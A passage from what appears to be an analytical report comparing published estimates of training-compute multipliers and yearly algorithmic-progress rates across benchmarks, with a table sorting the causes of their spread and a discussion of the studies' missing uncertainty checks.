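3. The 95% factor is 1.06 for the multiplier, and 1.01 for the yearly rate over five years.

The published range for the multiplier spans a factor of nearly 100, so item noise on the new model's score explains almost none of it. Most of the uncertainty must come from the reference curve and the compute estimates.

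On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 7.5 over about a year and a half, or 3.8× a year, which is within the range from MMLU. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different models and periods. Both benchmarks also mainly test academic knowledge, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen on a programming test.

The Rosetta Stone paper comes closest to a formal test between groups of benchmarks. To find out whether developers train their models for particular tests, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading companies report results with ten on which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, they also divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each choice of reference benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference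 was not significant.

With a slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute. If companies had only recently begun to train for these benchmarks, multipliers measured on them could be up to twice as large as on the others. If old and new models benefited equally from this training, the effect would cancel out. The test can't distinguish these cases because it compares the average capability of models, not the gain from one method to the next.

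TasteVal's single-task multipliers do not show how much training-compute multipliers vary between benchmarks, because the TasteVal figures measure compute used for experiments and come from only a few runs per task.

### Sorting the spreads by cause

| What varies | Published yearly rates | Narrower comparison | Main reasons for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and method (central estimates in Epoch AI's survey) | 3 to 20 | 2.7 to 20 from one set of capability scores | Method and data; stated errors cover the rest |
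| Threshold on the Intelligence Index | 2.1 to 30,000 | 8.6 to 16 with more than two years of data | Short periods and compute errors |
| Capability bucket | 2 to 400 | 2 to 40 with one choice of separate buckets | Few models, wide buckets, possibly short periods |
| ImageNet accuracy | 2.9 to 246,000 | 2.9 to 4.7 without the top threshold | Few models near the highest accuracy reached |
| Formula for perplexity | 1.5 to 64 | 1.8 to 6.3 with one formula | Choice of formula |
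| Reference model for perplexity | 1.8 to 4.1 | Not available | Probably the choice of models |

Some of the narrower ranges are more trustworthy than others. For the Intelligence Index, the rule depends only on the length of the data, so an analyst could fix it in advance. For the capability buckets, another equally valid choice restores the full 200-fold range. Using one formula for perplexity narrows the range only by ignoring uncertainty about which formula to use.

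Two differences might survive better data, both between score levels rather than between skills. One is the rise from 2.9× to 4.7× a year between low and high accuracy on ImageNet, which would fit with gains that grow with scale. The other is the rate of 210× at the threshold of 25 on the Intelligence Index. Compute errors of a factor of 3 are too small to explain that rate, but errors of a factor of 10 might explain it.

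None of these studies has applied all the checks. Scher gives no interval for the rate at any single threshold, Ho and colleagues give none for their buckets, and Erdil and Besiroglu give none for their accuracy levels. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treat uncertainty most thoroughly, but their headline rate is the same for every benchmark. None of the studies reports one new method's training-compute multiplier on several benchmarks, with a separate reference curve for each benchmark and intervals that include the curve's error. Without such results, no one can calculate how much multipliers truly vary between benchmarks.
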